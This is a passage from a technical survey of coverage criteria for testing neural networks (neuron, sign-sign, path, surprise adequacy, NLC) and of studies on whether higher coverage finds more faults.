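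Ma and colleagues tested pair coverage on two small digit networks. They made 10,000 random variations of each of 1,000 images, changing no pixel by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 266 of the images, at least one network misclassified some variation. They then sampled 50 of the remaining 734 images and used a linear programming solver, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints. The solver constructed inputs that covered missing configurations while changing the image as little as possible. Each network misclassified at least one constructed input for every one of the 50 images. Sparse coverage of pairs reached 94 and 98 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the random variations.

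This is a good result for the whole method, but random noise is a weak baseline. The experiment didn't test the solver with simpler targets, such as single neurons. As with DeepXplore, the result therefore doesn't show how much the criterion contributed and how much the search did.

### Sign changes between layers

Sun and colleagues join neurons in adjacent layers by adapting MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires each condition to change a decision on its own. They treat a neuron in one layer as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. In sign-sign coverage, a unit is one condition neuron together with one decision neuron, and it takes two inputs to cover it. Between the two inputs,

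1. the condition neuron must change sign,
2. every other neuron in its layer must keep its sign, and
3. the decision neuron must change sign.

The sign is that of the weighted sum before the neuron turns negative values into zero, and a sum of zero counts as positive. Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small network in which three condition neurons feed a decision neuron with weights 2, −7 and 1. Two inputs give these sums:

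| Input | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Condition 1 and the decision change sign while the other two conditions keep theirs, so the two inputs cover the unit. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that condition 1 affects the decision independently.

In the paper's own example, however, condition 2 causes the decision to change even though it keeps its sign. Its output rises from 0 to 2, and multiplying that by its weight of −7 gives the decision neuron's entire sum of −14. If its output had stayed at 0, the sum would have been 0, which counts as positive, and the decision would not have changed. MC/DC avoids this problem in ordinary programs because a true-or-false condition that keeps its value has not changed at all, whereas a neuron's output can change a great deal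 without changing sign.

Three companion criteria replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value, and the tester decides what counts as large. All four are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. For example, a decision neuron that changes sign must be positive on one of the two inputs, so full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero.

Sun and colleagues used a solver to generate tests for ten small digit-recognition networks. The tests reached between 86.7 and 100 percent sign-sign coverage, and adversarial examples made up 5.8 to 18.9 percent of the test pairs. As a shortcut, Sun and colleagues kept only the ten strongest incoming connections of each decision neuron, and got similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples from far fewer units.

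### Paths through the network

DeepPath, a 2019 proposal that Guo and colleagues describe, treats a chain of neurons, one from each of several successive layers, as the counterpart of a path through a program. It marks each neuron in the chain as on or off, and each chain with a particular sequence of these states is one unit of coverage.

Xie and colleagues object that such criteria are not clearly related to how a network reaches its answer. Their criterion, neuron path coverage (NPC), keeps only the neurons that mattered most for a given answer. It finds them using layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the predicted class's score backwards through the network. Each neuron receives a share according to its contribution, and the shares in every layer add up to the original score. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form the input's critical decision path.

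To avoid listing a separate path for every training image, Xie and colleagues divide the paths within each predicted class into groups and merge each group into one abstract path. With ten classes and four groups per class, a network of any size has 40 abstract paths. One version of the criterion compares a test's path with the abstract path of its group, and the other compares activations along the path.

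When Xie and colleagues masked the outputs of the neurons on these paths, the network's predictions changed in 98.9 percent of cases on average, so the selected neurons are important to the predictions. The criterion also depends on different paths representing different logic, as branches of a program do, and this is harder to establish.

### How the lists grow

The table shows the number of units for a network with three hidden layers, first with 100 neurons in each and then with 1,000.

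| Unit | 3 × 100 neurons | 3 × 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 300 | 3,000 |
| One of 1,000 sections of a neuron's range | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Condition and decision neuron (sign-sign) | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Configuration of 2 neurons in a layer | 59,400 | 6 million |
| Configuration of 3 neurons in a layer | 3.9 million | 4 billion |
| On/off path through all three layers | 8 million | 8 billion |
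| Top-2 pattern | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| On/off state of the whole network | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁹⁰³ |

If the layers are ten times wider, there are ten times as many single-neuron units, about a hundred times as many pairs, and about a thousand times as many triples and three-layer paths. A layer of s neurons has s(s − 1)/2 pairs with four configurations each, and two adjacent layers of s neurons have s² sign-sign units. A path through m layers of s neurons has (2s)ᵐ possible versions, so the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

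The last row describes safety coverage, which requires a test for every reachable on/off state of the network. Sun and colleagues dismiss it as computationally intractable. Full coverage of top-k patterns or of long paths is just as infeasible for a large network, although counting the patterns a test suite produces takes little computation.

Pairs are a borderline case. Two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each have almost 17 million sign-sign units. Sun and colleagues' solver needed about half a second to a second per unit on networks with a few hundred neurons. At half a second each, covering 17 million units one by one would take 97 days, and each call would take longer on a larger network. For VGG16, a large network that classifies photographs, they replaced the solver with a faster gradient search and tried 2,000 randomly chosen units, each joining two groups of neurons. Ma and colleagues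 also say that their solver's ability to handle real-world networks is a big concern.

Language models are larger still. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) considered only criteria whose computing time grows at most polynomially with model size.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Coverage criteria don't generate tests. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepGauge had no test generator and used existing attacks. Other researchers generated tests with coverage-guided fuzzing, a technique from ordinary software testing that repeatedly mutates inputs and uses coverage to decide which results to mutate further.

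Guo and colleagues describe a loop that, in its usual form, works as follows:

1. Pick a seed from a pool of inputs.
2. Mutate it, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening an image.
3. Discard the result if it has changed so much that the correct answer may have changed too.
4. Run the network on it and record the output and the activations.
5. If the output is wrong, save the input as a failure.
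6. If the input raises coverage, add it to the pool.
7. Repeat until the time runs out.

The last steps are the main difference from DeepXplore, which moves on to the next original seed after each search. A fuzzer can mutate an input it has already mutated, so it can reach unusual inputs through a series of small changes. The fuzzer also works without gradients.

Suppose the pool contains only input 1 from the three-neuron example, with activations (1, 6, 0), and the fuzzer uses five-section coverage. If a mutated input gives (1.5, 6.5, 0.5), the activations fall in the same three sections, so the fuzzer drops it. The fuzzer would keep a mutated input that gives (4, 6, 12), because it puts neuron A in a new section.

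This filter is useful only if the units of coverage are neither too coarse nor too fine. Once neuron coverage reaches 100 percent, no mutation can raise it, so the fuzzer stops adding inputs. With top-k patterns on a large network, nearly every mutation may count as new, so the fuzzer would keep almost everything.

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter are two early fuzzers for neural networks. DeepHunter uses the criteria from DeepGauge, according to *RobOT*. Guo and colleagues report that it favors seeds it has mutated less often but keeps a minimum chance of selecting the others. It applies only mild image transformations and limits both the number of pixels that may change and the largest change to any pixel. These limits matter because no person labels the mutated images. DeepHunter counts a different prediction as a failure, on the assumption that the mutated image still shows what the seed showed.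 That assumption would be wrong if the fuzzer turned a 6 upside down, because the network would be right to call it a 9.

TensorFuzz compares the activations on a new input with those on the inputs it has kept, rather than dividing activations into fixed units. It keeps the new input if the nearest of those earlier activations is farther away than a set distance. With a distance of 2, it would drop a mutation with activations (1.5, 6.5, 0.5), which is 0.9 away from (1, 6, 0), and keep one with activations (4, 6, 12), which is 12.4 away.

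This rule works as a filter, but the number of inputs it keeps is a poor coverage score. Sun and colleagues object that its maximum is unclear. The score also depends on the order of the tests. For example, with one neuron, a distance threshold of 2 and inputs whose activations are 0, 1.5 and 3, in that order, TensorFuzz keeps the first and the third. If the input with activation 1.5 comes first, TensorFuzz keeps only that one, because the other two are both within 2 of it.

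*TensorFuzz* (2018) reports that its fuzzer found numerical errors, which occur when a calculation inside the network produces an invalid number. The fuzzer also found inputs on which a network disagreed with its quantized version, a copy that stores numbers with less precision to save memory. In recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text one step at a time, it triggered undesirable behavior. Detecting the first two kinds of problem requires no labels, because an invalid number is wrong for any input and the original network can serve as the oracle for the quantized one.

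Ma and colleagues' random variations exposed misclassifications for more than a quarter of their images, so Sun and colleagues' claim, citing TensorFuzz, that random test generation is prohibitively inefficient for neural networks is too sweeping. Coverage-guided fuzzing is more useful when failures are rare and an input can approach them in steps that increase coverage.

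## Measuring surprise and spread instead of counting neurons

TensorFuzz compares an input's activations with those of earlier tests to determine whether to keep it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare them with activations from the training data instead. They expect a network to make more mistakes on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and they want a test suite to cover the full range from familiar to very unfamiliar inputs.

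They also object that counting neurons loses information. A neuron counts as outside its training range whether its output is slightly or far outside it, and a count for a whole test suite doesn't show which inputs are useful. Surprise adequacy scores each input separately.

### Two ways to measure surprise

An input's activation trace is the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. Let a(x) be the trace of input x and T the set of training inputs.

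Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) depends on how densely the training traces are packed around a(x). It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve K on every training trace and averages the heights of the curves at a(x):

f(x) = (1 / |T|) · Σ K(a(x) − a(t)) over all t in T

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

When fewer training traces are nearby, f(x) is lower and the surprise is higher. For a classifier, T includes only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as x.

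Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio:

DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

Here distₐ is the distance from a(x) to the nearest training trace in the class the network predicts for x, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. DSA is high when a(x) is far from the predicted class compared with the gap between classes. It is defined only for classifiers, so it doesn't apply to a network that outputs a steering angle.

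For a small example, take a layer with one neuron. On three training pictures of cars it outputs 1, 2 and 3, and on two of faces it outputs 7 and 8. The network calls two new pictures cars, and the neuron outputs 4 on the first and 6 on the second. With bell curves of standard deviation 1, the scores are:

| Activation | f(x) | LSA | distₐ | dist_b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
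| 6 | 0.0015 | 6.49 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The second picture is more surprising by both measures. A real layer has many neurons, so each trace is a long list of numbers, but the formulas are the same.

### From surprise to surprise coverage

To score a test suite, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound U, divide the range from 0 to U into n equal bins, and calculate the share that contain at least one test's surprise value. With U = 2 and four bins, the DSA values 0.25 and 0.75 fall in different bins, so surprise coverage is 2/4. With U = 4 and four bins, both fall in the first bin and coverage is 1/4.

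Once the tester has fixed U, the bins and the training data, adding tests can't lower the score and their order doesn't matter. The score has a maximum of 100 percent only because the tester chose U as the upper limit on surprise. Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that there is no natural list of targets, since an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising. A picture of a traffic sign might have a very high surprise value for an animal classifier but be irrelevant to testing it. Kim and colleagues set U by hand, and for LSA it ranged from 5 for one steering network to 2,000 for a digit network.

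The networks were less accurate on more surprising test images, both for digits and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. DSA also separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. On the digit network, a random adversarial example had a 97 to 99 percent chance of being ranked as more suspicious than a random ordinary image, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the chance was 72 to 93 percent, depending on the attack.

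The choice of layer can reverse the result. For the Carlini and Wagner attack on digits, LSA scored 99 percent in the first layer and 38 percent in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were less surprising than the ordinary images.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo also tried to show that a set of inputs is better when it covers a wide range of surprise. They retrained networks on 100 adversarial or synthetic images drawn from increasingly wide ranges of surprise, and the full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. The paper's headline improvement of 77.5 percent is the relative rise in accuracy on one kind of adversarial digit, from 15.6 percent with the narrowest range to 27.7 percent with the widest. The network still got nearly three quarters of those digits wrong. When they measured surprise with LSA instead, the widest range did worse than the narrowest on the same digits.

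In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same digit network 100 times and found another source of instability. LSA's ability to detect adversarial examples varied from 0.88 to 0.96 between copies (on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5), while DSA's varied by only about 0.02. DSA compares every test with the whole training set, so speed matters. Weiss and colleagues made it up to 33 times faster, and found that it detected adversarial digits almost as well with a third of the training data.

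Many of the experiments in their review of later research used surprise to select or rank individual inputs, which requires no upper bound or bins.

### NLC and the spread of a layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for measuring coverage, because neurons in a layer work together and one that stays below a threshold can still affect the network's output. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread.

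They derived it from eight design requirements. Four concern what to measure: the exact values of the activations, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's activations, and how the density of that distribution varies. The other four are practical requirements that a criterion be able to use the training data, run as matrix calculations, update with little computation as tests arrive, and have no settings for the tester to choose. None of the eight requires that the score never fall when tests are added, that it ignore their order, or that it have a known maximum.

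NLC is calculated as follows:

1. For each neuron, compute the variance of its activations over the test suite, which is the average squared distance from their mean.
2. For each pair of neurons in a layer, compute the covariance. This is positive if the two tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no such linear relationship.
3. Arrange these numbers in a covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal.
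4. Add up the absolute values of all the entries (the matrix's norm, in the paper's terms) and divide by the square of the number of neurons in the layer.
5. Add up the results for all layers.

In symbols, for layers l with mₗ neurons each,

NLC = Σₗ (1 / mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

For example, suppose a layer has neurons A and B, and two tests produce the activations (0, 0) and (2, 4). The variance of A is 1, the variance of B is 4 and their covariance is 2. The entries of the covariance matrix are 1, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 9, so the layer's score is 9/4, or 2.25.

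Variance can fall when tests are added, so Yuan and colleagues update the score only when a new batch of tests raises it. They interpret a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behavior.

Their main experiment compared three test suites. One was a standard test set of real images. The other two contained noisy copies of just 100 of those images, and were one and ten times the size of the standard set. The table shows how much each suite added to the training data's coverage on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Surprise coverage is given as a number of bins.

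| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| 100-section coverage | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Surprise coverage (LSA, bins of width 1) | 196 | 423 | 628 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Real images scored highest under NLC on all six combinations of image network and dataset, and so did real reviews on a network that classifies text. Under most of the other criteria, the largest suite scored highest. NLC has this advantage because variance and covariance are averages, so they don't grow just because there are more tests.

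*CC* (Ji, Ma and Yuan, 2023) takes the study of relations between neurons further with causality-aware coverage, which uses statistical tests of independence to infer how neurons causally influence later ones. A test suite gains coverage when its inputs reveal new causal relations. Ji and colleagues report that the criterion outperformed earlier ones on real inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained the network to respond to.

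### The 2026 critique of NLC

In a critique of NLC, Kim and colleagues developed the three properties of a coverage criterion described earlier. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo worked on both the critique and the original surprise adequacy paper, so they had a stake in a competing criterion that NLC had outperformed, but their mathematical objections are easy to check.

NLC counts only increases, so it never falls, but its final value depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues show this with their earlier variance example, which has one pair of tests at ±10 and another at ±5. If the tester runs the ±10 pair first, the score is 100 and stays there because the other pair is discarded. If the ±5 pair runs first, the score starts at 25 and rises to only 62.5 with the second pair.

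To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. Depending on the network, the lowest NLC was 0.84 to 4.22 percent below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46 to 10.42 percent below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size wouldn't reverse the large gaps between suites in the table above, but they would matter to a team checking whether this month's tests were slightly better than last month's.

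The lack of a maximum is more serious. An NLC of 1.03 doesn't show how much remains to be tested, and it can't be compared with another network's score. The same type of network scored 6,006 on ImageNet. The scale of the activations is also partly arbitrary. If neurons output either zero or a positive sum, an engineer can multiply a hidden layer's activations by ten, divide the next layer's weights by ten and get exactly the same answers, but that layer's contribution to NLC would be 100 times larger.

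Differences in scale also let one layer dominate NLC. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89 percent of NLC in every case they measured. Yuan and colleagues meant to include information from every layer, although it could be argued that later layers deserve more weight because they represent more abstract features. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, but two test suites may then be impossible to rank if each does better on a different layer.

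Adding up the matrix entries is also a problem because, as Kim and colleagues show, layers with quite different correlation patterns can have the same total, and each covariance counts twice while each variance counts once. The total can even fall when the tests become more varied. In the two-neuron example, suppose we add tests with activations (0, 4) and (2, 0) to the original (0, 0) and (2, 4). The suite now includes every combination of a low or high A with a low or high B. The variances are still 1 and 4, but the covariance drops to zero, so the raw score falls from 2.25 to 1.25. Under the rule of counting only increases, the two new tests would add nothing to the score.

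Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which reflects the volume over which the activations spread. For two neurons, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. In this example it rises from 0 to 4, as it should. But it is also zero whenever a single neuron never varies, or when the number of tests doesn't exceed the number of neurons in the layer. Kim and colleagues say that the determinant takes more computation and would not fix the more fundamental problems of order and the lack of a maximum.

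### Was diversity the right answer key?

Yuan and colleagues had no independent measure of each suite's quality. They assumed that the real images were more diverse than the noisy copies and that a good criterion should score them higher. Kim and colleagues object that coverage and diversity are different, and that diversity depends on the observer. Two pictures that look identical to a person can produce very different activations.

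As a counterexample, they selected 100 CIFAR-10 images to represent different groups of activations and made noisy copies of them. The copies' average activation pattern was very close to that of the full test set, as it was when they chose the 100 images at random. Copies of 100 images from a single group were much less similar to the full set. This shows that a small set can resemble a large one on average, but not that it is equally varied. Most testers would rather have 10,000 different photographs than noisy copies of 100, so Yuan and colleagues' assumption seems reasonable on this point.

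The objection applies more strongly to a second assumption. Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 test images and added adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. They assumed that this set should score lower than the full set of 10,000 unaltered images, and only NLC consistently gave it a lower score. Kim and colleagues reply that such changes move images toward the boundary between two answers, where a later version of the network might fail. They checked this with 101 mutants, which are networks with deliberately introduced development mistakes. The altered images exposed 46 of them and the ordinary test images 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result makes it hard to treat them as obviously worse.

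The critics recommend judging criteria on many kinds of fault, including artificial ones, rather than on an assumed ranking of test suites. Researchers who need a ranking can build a series of suites, each containing all the tests in the one before, so each suite is at least as strong as the one before.

### Covering a separate model

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) also measures coverage against a known maximum, but without looking inside the tested network. It uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, trained on the tested network's training inputs. The autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. The possible lists form its latent space, and training pushes the numbers toward a standard bell curve.

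One of their datasets consists of 4,096-pixel pictures of simple shapes. The autoencoder encodes each picture as six numbers, five of which roughly correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth carries almost no information, so the method does not use it.

The score is calculated in four steps:

1. Discard tests that look unlike the training data, so that nonsense images can't raise coverage.
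2. Convert each remaining test into its latent numbers.
3. Divide the range of each useful number into intervals.
4. Count the combinations of intervals that the tests cover, for example for every pair of numbers, and divide by the number of feasible combinations.

With five useful numbers and three intervals each, there are ten pairs of numbers with nine combinations per pair, or 90 units. One test covers ten of them. If all 90 are feasible and a suite covers 72, its coverage is 80 percent. Covering every full combination would be impossible in practice for larger datasets, some of which have around 10⁸¹ full combinations.

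The bell-curve structure makes the denominator computable. The tester decides how much of the input distribution to cover, perhaps 95 percent for an ordinary product and 99.999 percent for a critical one, and the method excludes combinations outside that region. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that a companion tool can generate tests with full coverage under this approach.

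The drawback is that the score contains no information about the tested network. Two networks trained on the same data would get the same coverage from the same tests, even if one had learned a dangerous shortcut. The method is also limited by gaps in its training data. If the data contain no pictures taken in snow, the latent space probably has no region for snow, and the filter may reject snowy test images as unrealistic.

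### A search score and an adequacy criterion

Yuan and colleagues anticipated the objection that NLC has no known maximum. They wrote that they did not try to establish one because nobody can currently eliminate mispredictions, and that developers should push NLC as high as they can. This is sensible advice for a search. A fuzzer only uses the score to decide whether to keep a mutated input, so the score can be unbounded, have no natural units and depend on what the fuzzer has tried before.

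NLC seems to guide fuzzing well. Yuan and colleagues ran a fuzzer on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, starting from 1,000 images. When the fuzzer kept only mutations that raised NLC, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images kept, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random mutation. Guided by neuron coverage, the fuzzer kept only 1,817 images, of which 1,063 caused errors. The comparison with random mutation somewhat favors NLC, because the fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations before keeping one, while the random method kept the first. Kim and colleagues nevertheless consider this part of the study properly designed and agree that NLC can be useful for generating tests.

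An adequacy criterion must instead help a tester decide whether the testing done so far is enough. For that, the tester needs to know what is still missing. A score that stops rising doesn't show this, because the search may have missed targets that other inputs could reach. Dola and colleagues make the same point about coverage measures in general. Without knowing how many targets are feasible, a tester can watch for saturation but can't conclude that a suite is adequate.

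Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could serve this purpose without settings or predefined regions, but they suggest that the volume covered by the activations might work. If this is the volume of the region enclosing all the tests' activations, new tests can't shrink it and their order doesn't matter. But turning it into a percentage would still require deciding where the region of relevant activations ends.

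## Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testers who judge a test suite by its coverage assume that suites with higher coverage find more faults. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams checked this assumption on networks that classify images, recognize spoken words or steer cars. Most found a weak or inconsistent relationship between coverage and the number of faults found. But the teams defined faults differently, and some of their experiments are weaker evidence against coverage than the papers' titles suggest.

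An ideal experiment would take many test suites of the same size for one network and count the different faults each one exposes. It would generate all the tests by the same method, so that a stronger attack could not explain a difference between suites. Most of the studies differ from this design in at least one way.

### The effect of suite size

Larger test suites tend to cover more and find more faults, in neural networks as in Java programs. The *DeepGauge* experiment did not control for suite size. Its test sets with adversarial examples were twice as large as those without.

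*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020; not the Chen team that studied ordinary software) found that adding adversarial examples raised coverage no more than adding the same number of ordinary images. The team started with 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which covered 58.53 percent of the sections in a ResNet-20 network under k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples from the CW attack raised coverage to 63.83 percent, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50 percent.

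*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper by Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), had already raised a related doubt. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions into which the criteria divide a network's activations, and argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search used to generate the tests. The study was preliminary and used only two datasets, but DeepXplore's ablation is consistent with their argument.

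### Making an attack raise coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues controlled for suite size by giving every suite 100 images, with each class equally represented. They altered the images with CW and with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the network's error, within a fixed limit on the total change. They produced 2,095 suites for eight networks: four that read digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two versions of the DAVE-2 steering network. The networks ranged in size from 478 to 563,210 neurons.

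An altered image counted as a fault if the network misclassified it. A steering network outputs an angle, so the researchers divided the possible angles into 25 two-degree intervals and treated each as a class. A suite's score was its attack success rate, the share of its images that the network misclassified.

To make coverage vary, they added a term to each attack's objective. In the CW version, the search looks for the change δ to an image x that minimizes

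α · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ D(l) over the targeted layers l

The first term gets smaller as the network moves toward a wrong answer. The second is the largest change to any pixel. In the third, D(l) measures how unevenly activation is spread across the neurons in layer l. Evening it out raises low activations toward the average, so more neurons should pass the coverage threshold. The weight λ was either 0 or a power of ten from 1 to 100,000.

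The extra term usually raised neuron coverage. With the threshold at 0.2, average coverage rose on all eight networks, by 4 to 55 percent of its starting value. At 0.75, however, it fell by 16 percent on one of the steering networks.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated neuron coverage with attack success and with two other properties they wanted in a test suite, naturalness and output impartiality. They measured naturalness with two standard scores for computer-generated images. The Inception Score is high when a separate image classifier labels each image confidently and its labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered images with the originals and is lower when they are more alike. They left the digits out of the naturalness measurements because neither score suits digit images. Output impartiality is highest when the network's answers are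 spread evenly over the classes.

The researchers calculated 64 correlations for each property, covering different networks, attacks and thresholds (and, for naturalness, the two scores). They called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
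| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

"Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?" (2020) concludes that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite, because the tests find fewer defects, use less natural images and produce more biased predictions.

### How negative are the results?

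The two columns make coverage look worse than they should, because one counts only strong correlations and the other counts negative correlations of any strength. For attack success, 23 of the 64 correlations were positive and 33 were negative, and the paper gives no value for the other 8. One negative correlation (−0.83) and two positive ones were strong. At every threshold above zero, the average correlation across networks was between −0.08 and 0.09. These figures are what one would expect if coverage and attack success were generally unrelated, and they don't show that coverage does harm.

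The correlations also varied widely between networks, which the averages do not show. On ResNet-56, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. Both strong positive correlations came from a single digit network under the CW attack. Another digit network of the same general design had weak, mostly negative correlations under that attack. A tester could not know in advance which pattern a new network would follow.

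The claim about biased predictions has the least support. About two thirds of the correlations that had a value were positive, so higher coverage usually went with more balanced predictions. The average correlation was positive for both attacks at every threshold.

A separate experiment did find bias in one digit-recognition network. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40 percent, and the network then classified 45 percent of the images as 8s. Images of 8s tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so turning other digits into 8s is an easy way to raise coverage. This is a weakness of neuron coverage as a target, even though the wider set of correlations doesn't show the same bias.

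The naturalness result is better supported. FID got worse as coverage rose in 24 of 32 cases, and on the steering networks two of these correlations exceeded 0.95. The researchers call the effect invariable, which is too strong, because the other eight correlations went the other way, though none was stronger than −0.31.

### Two goals for one change

Attack success fell steadily as the researchers gave the coverage term more weight:

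| Weight of the coverage term (λ) | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

The design makes such a fall likely, so the result is weaker evidence against coverage than it appears. As in DeepXplore, each change has to serve two goals, which here are fooling the network and evening out its activations. Suppose the search compares two changes of equal size. The first has an attack term of 0.2, low enough to fool the network, and an unevenness of 0.9. The second has an attack term of 0.6, which leaves the network's answer correct, and an unevenness of 0.3. With λ at 0, the search selects the first change because 0.2 is less than 0.6. With λ at 1, the totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so it selects the second and the attack fails.

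Adding almost any second goal to the attack could make it succeed less often. A useful control would have replaced the coverage term with an unrelated one, such as making the picture slightly bluer, and checked whether attack success fell by the same amount. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the drop in the table is specific to coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues say that their result is about "correlation, not causation" and that they do not claim neuron coverage is useless. Their causal evidence is better than this suggests, since they set λ themselves and saw attack success fall, but it is evidence only about the effect of their added term. The correlations are harder to interpret because other settings varied too. For example, the researchers let PGD change each pixel by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and a larger limit could raise both coverage and attack success.

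They also examined suites from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a tool that tests steering networks by transforming road scenes. Only one correlation for DeepTest, with output impartiality, was strong enough to support the case for coverage, and none for DeepXplore were. Both tools had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. These results make it less likely that the negative findings are specific to one way of raising coverage, although DeepXplore has the same problem of competing goals.

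The study is therefore a good reason not to add a coverage term to an attack. It is much less informative about using a coverage criterion to grade existing tests, because nobody has optimized those tests for coverage.

### Suites that were not optimized for coverage

Chen and colleagues studied suites of this kind on nine combinations of network and dataset, including large photograph classifiers, two steering networks and a network that recognizes spoken words. For each network and attack, they drew 500 random suites at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). Each suite mixed ordinary inputs and adversarial examples in random proportions.

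They measured a suite's effectiveness by the share of its inputs that were adversarial and, separately, by the share that the network got wrong. The two measures gave nearly the same results because most of the adversarial examples fooled the network. The table below uses the first measure and suites of 1,000 inputs. It covers 29 combinations of network and attack, and "moderate" means a rank correlation of at least 0.4.

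| Criterion | Moderate or stronger positive | Weak positive | Not significant | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 1 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Strong activation coverage | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training range, did best of the five criteria that count neurons or their ranges. Neuron coverage never had a correlation above 0.34, and its lowest was −0.86. Suite size made little difference to the pattern.

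The correlation could change sign with the type of adversarial example. On the DAVE-2 steering network, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of images that had blocked-out patches, and −0.65 with the share that had altered lighting. The sign could also differ between criteria on the same suites. For patched images on Chauffeur, the other steering network, the correlation was 0.81 for strong activation coverage and −0.99 for k-multisection coverage.

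Chen and colleagues also tested sign-sign coverage, which Sun and colleagues adapted from MC/DC. It takes so long to measure that Chen's team tried only one network (VGG-16 on CIFAR-10), one attack (CW) and 200 suites. The correlation was −0.54, more negative than for any of the simpler criteria on that network and attack. This is a single case, but it doesn't support the idea that a more demanding criterion will track faults better.

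These negative correlations don't necessarily mean that a criterion has failed. The experiment counts a suite with 90 percent adversarial examples as better than one with 50 percent, even if all the adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. A mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs may well exercise a network more broadly than either kind alone. The experiment shows that testers can't reliably use coverage to estimate how many adversarial inputs a suite contains, but leaves open whether suites with higher coverage expose a wider range of weaknesses.

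Chen and colleagues also drew suites containing only ordinary inputs and measured the share the network got wrong. Of the 61 correlations, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. They attribute this to the network making so few errors on ordinary inputs that the suites had almost the same error rate.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the photograph classifiers made plenty of errors. VGG-19, for example, got about 35 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong. But randomly sampled suites contain very similar numbers of errors. A suite of 1,000 photographs would contain about 353 errors on average, and roughly two thirds of suites would have between 338 and 368. A criterion would have to be very sensitive to rank suites that differ so little, so this is a weak test of coverage on natural faults.

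### Surprise coverage did better, under one setting

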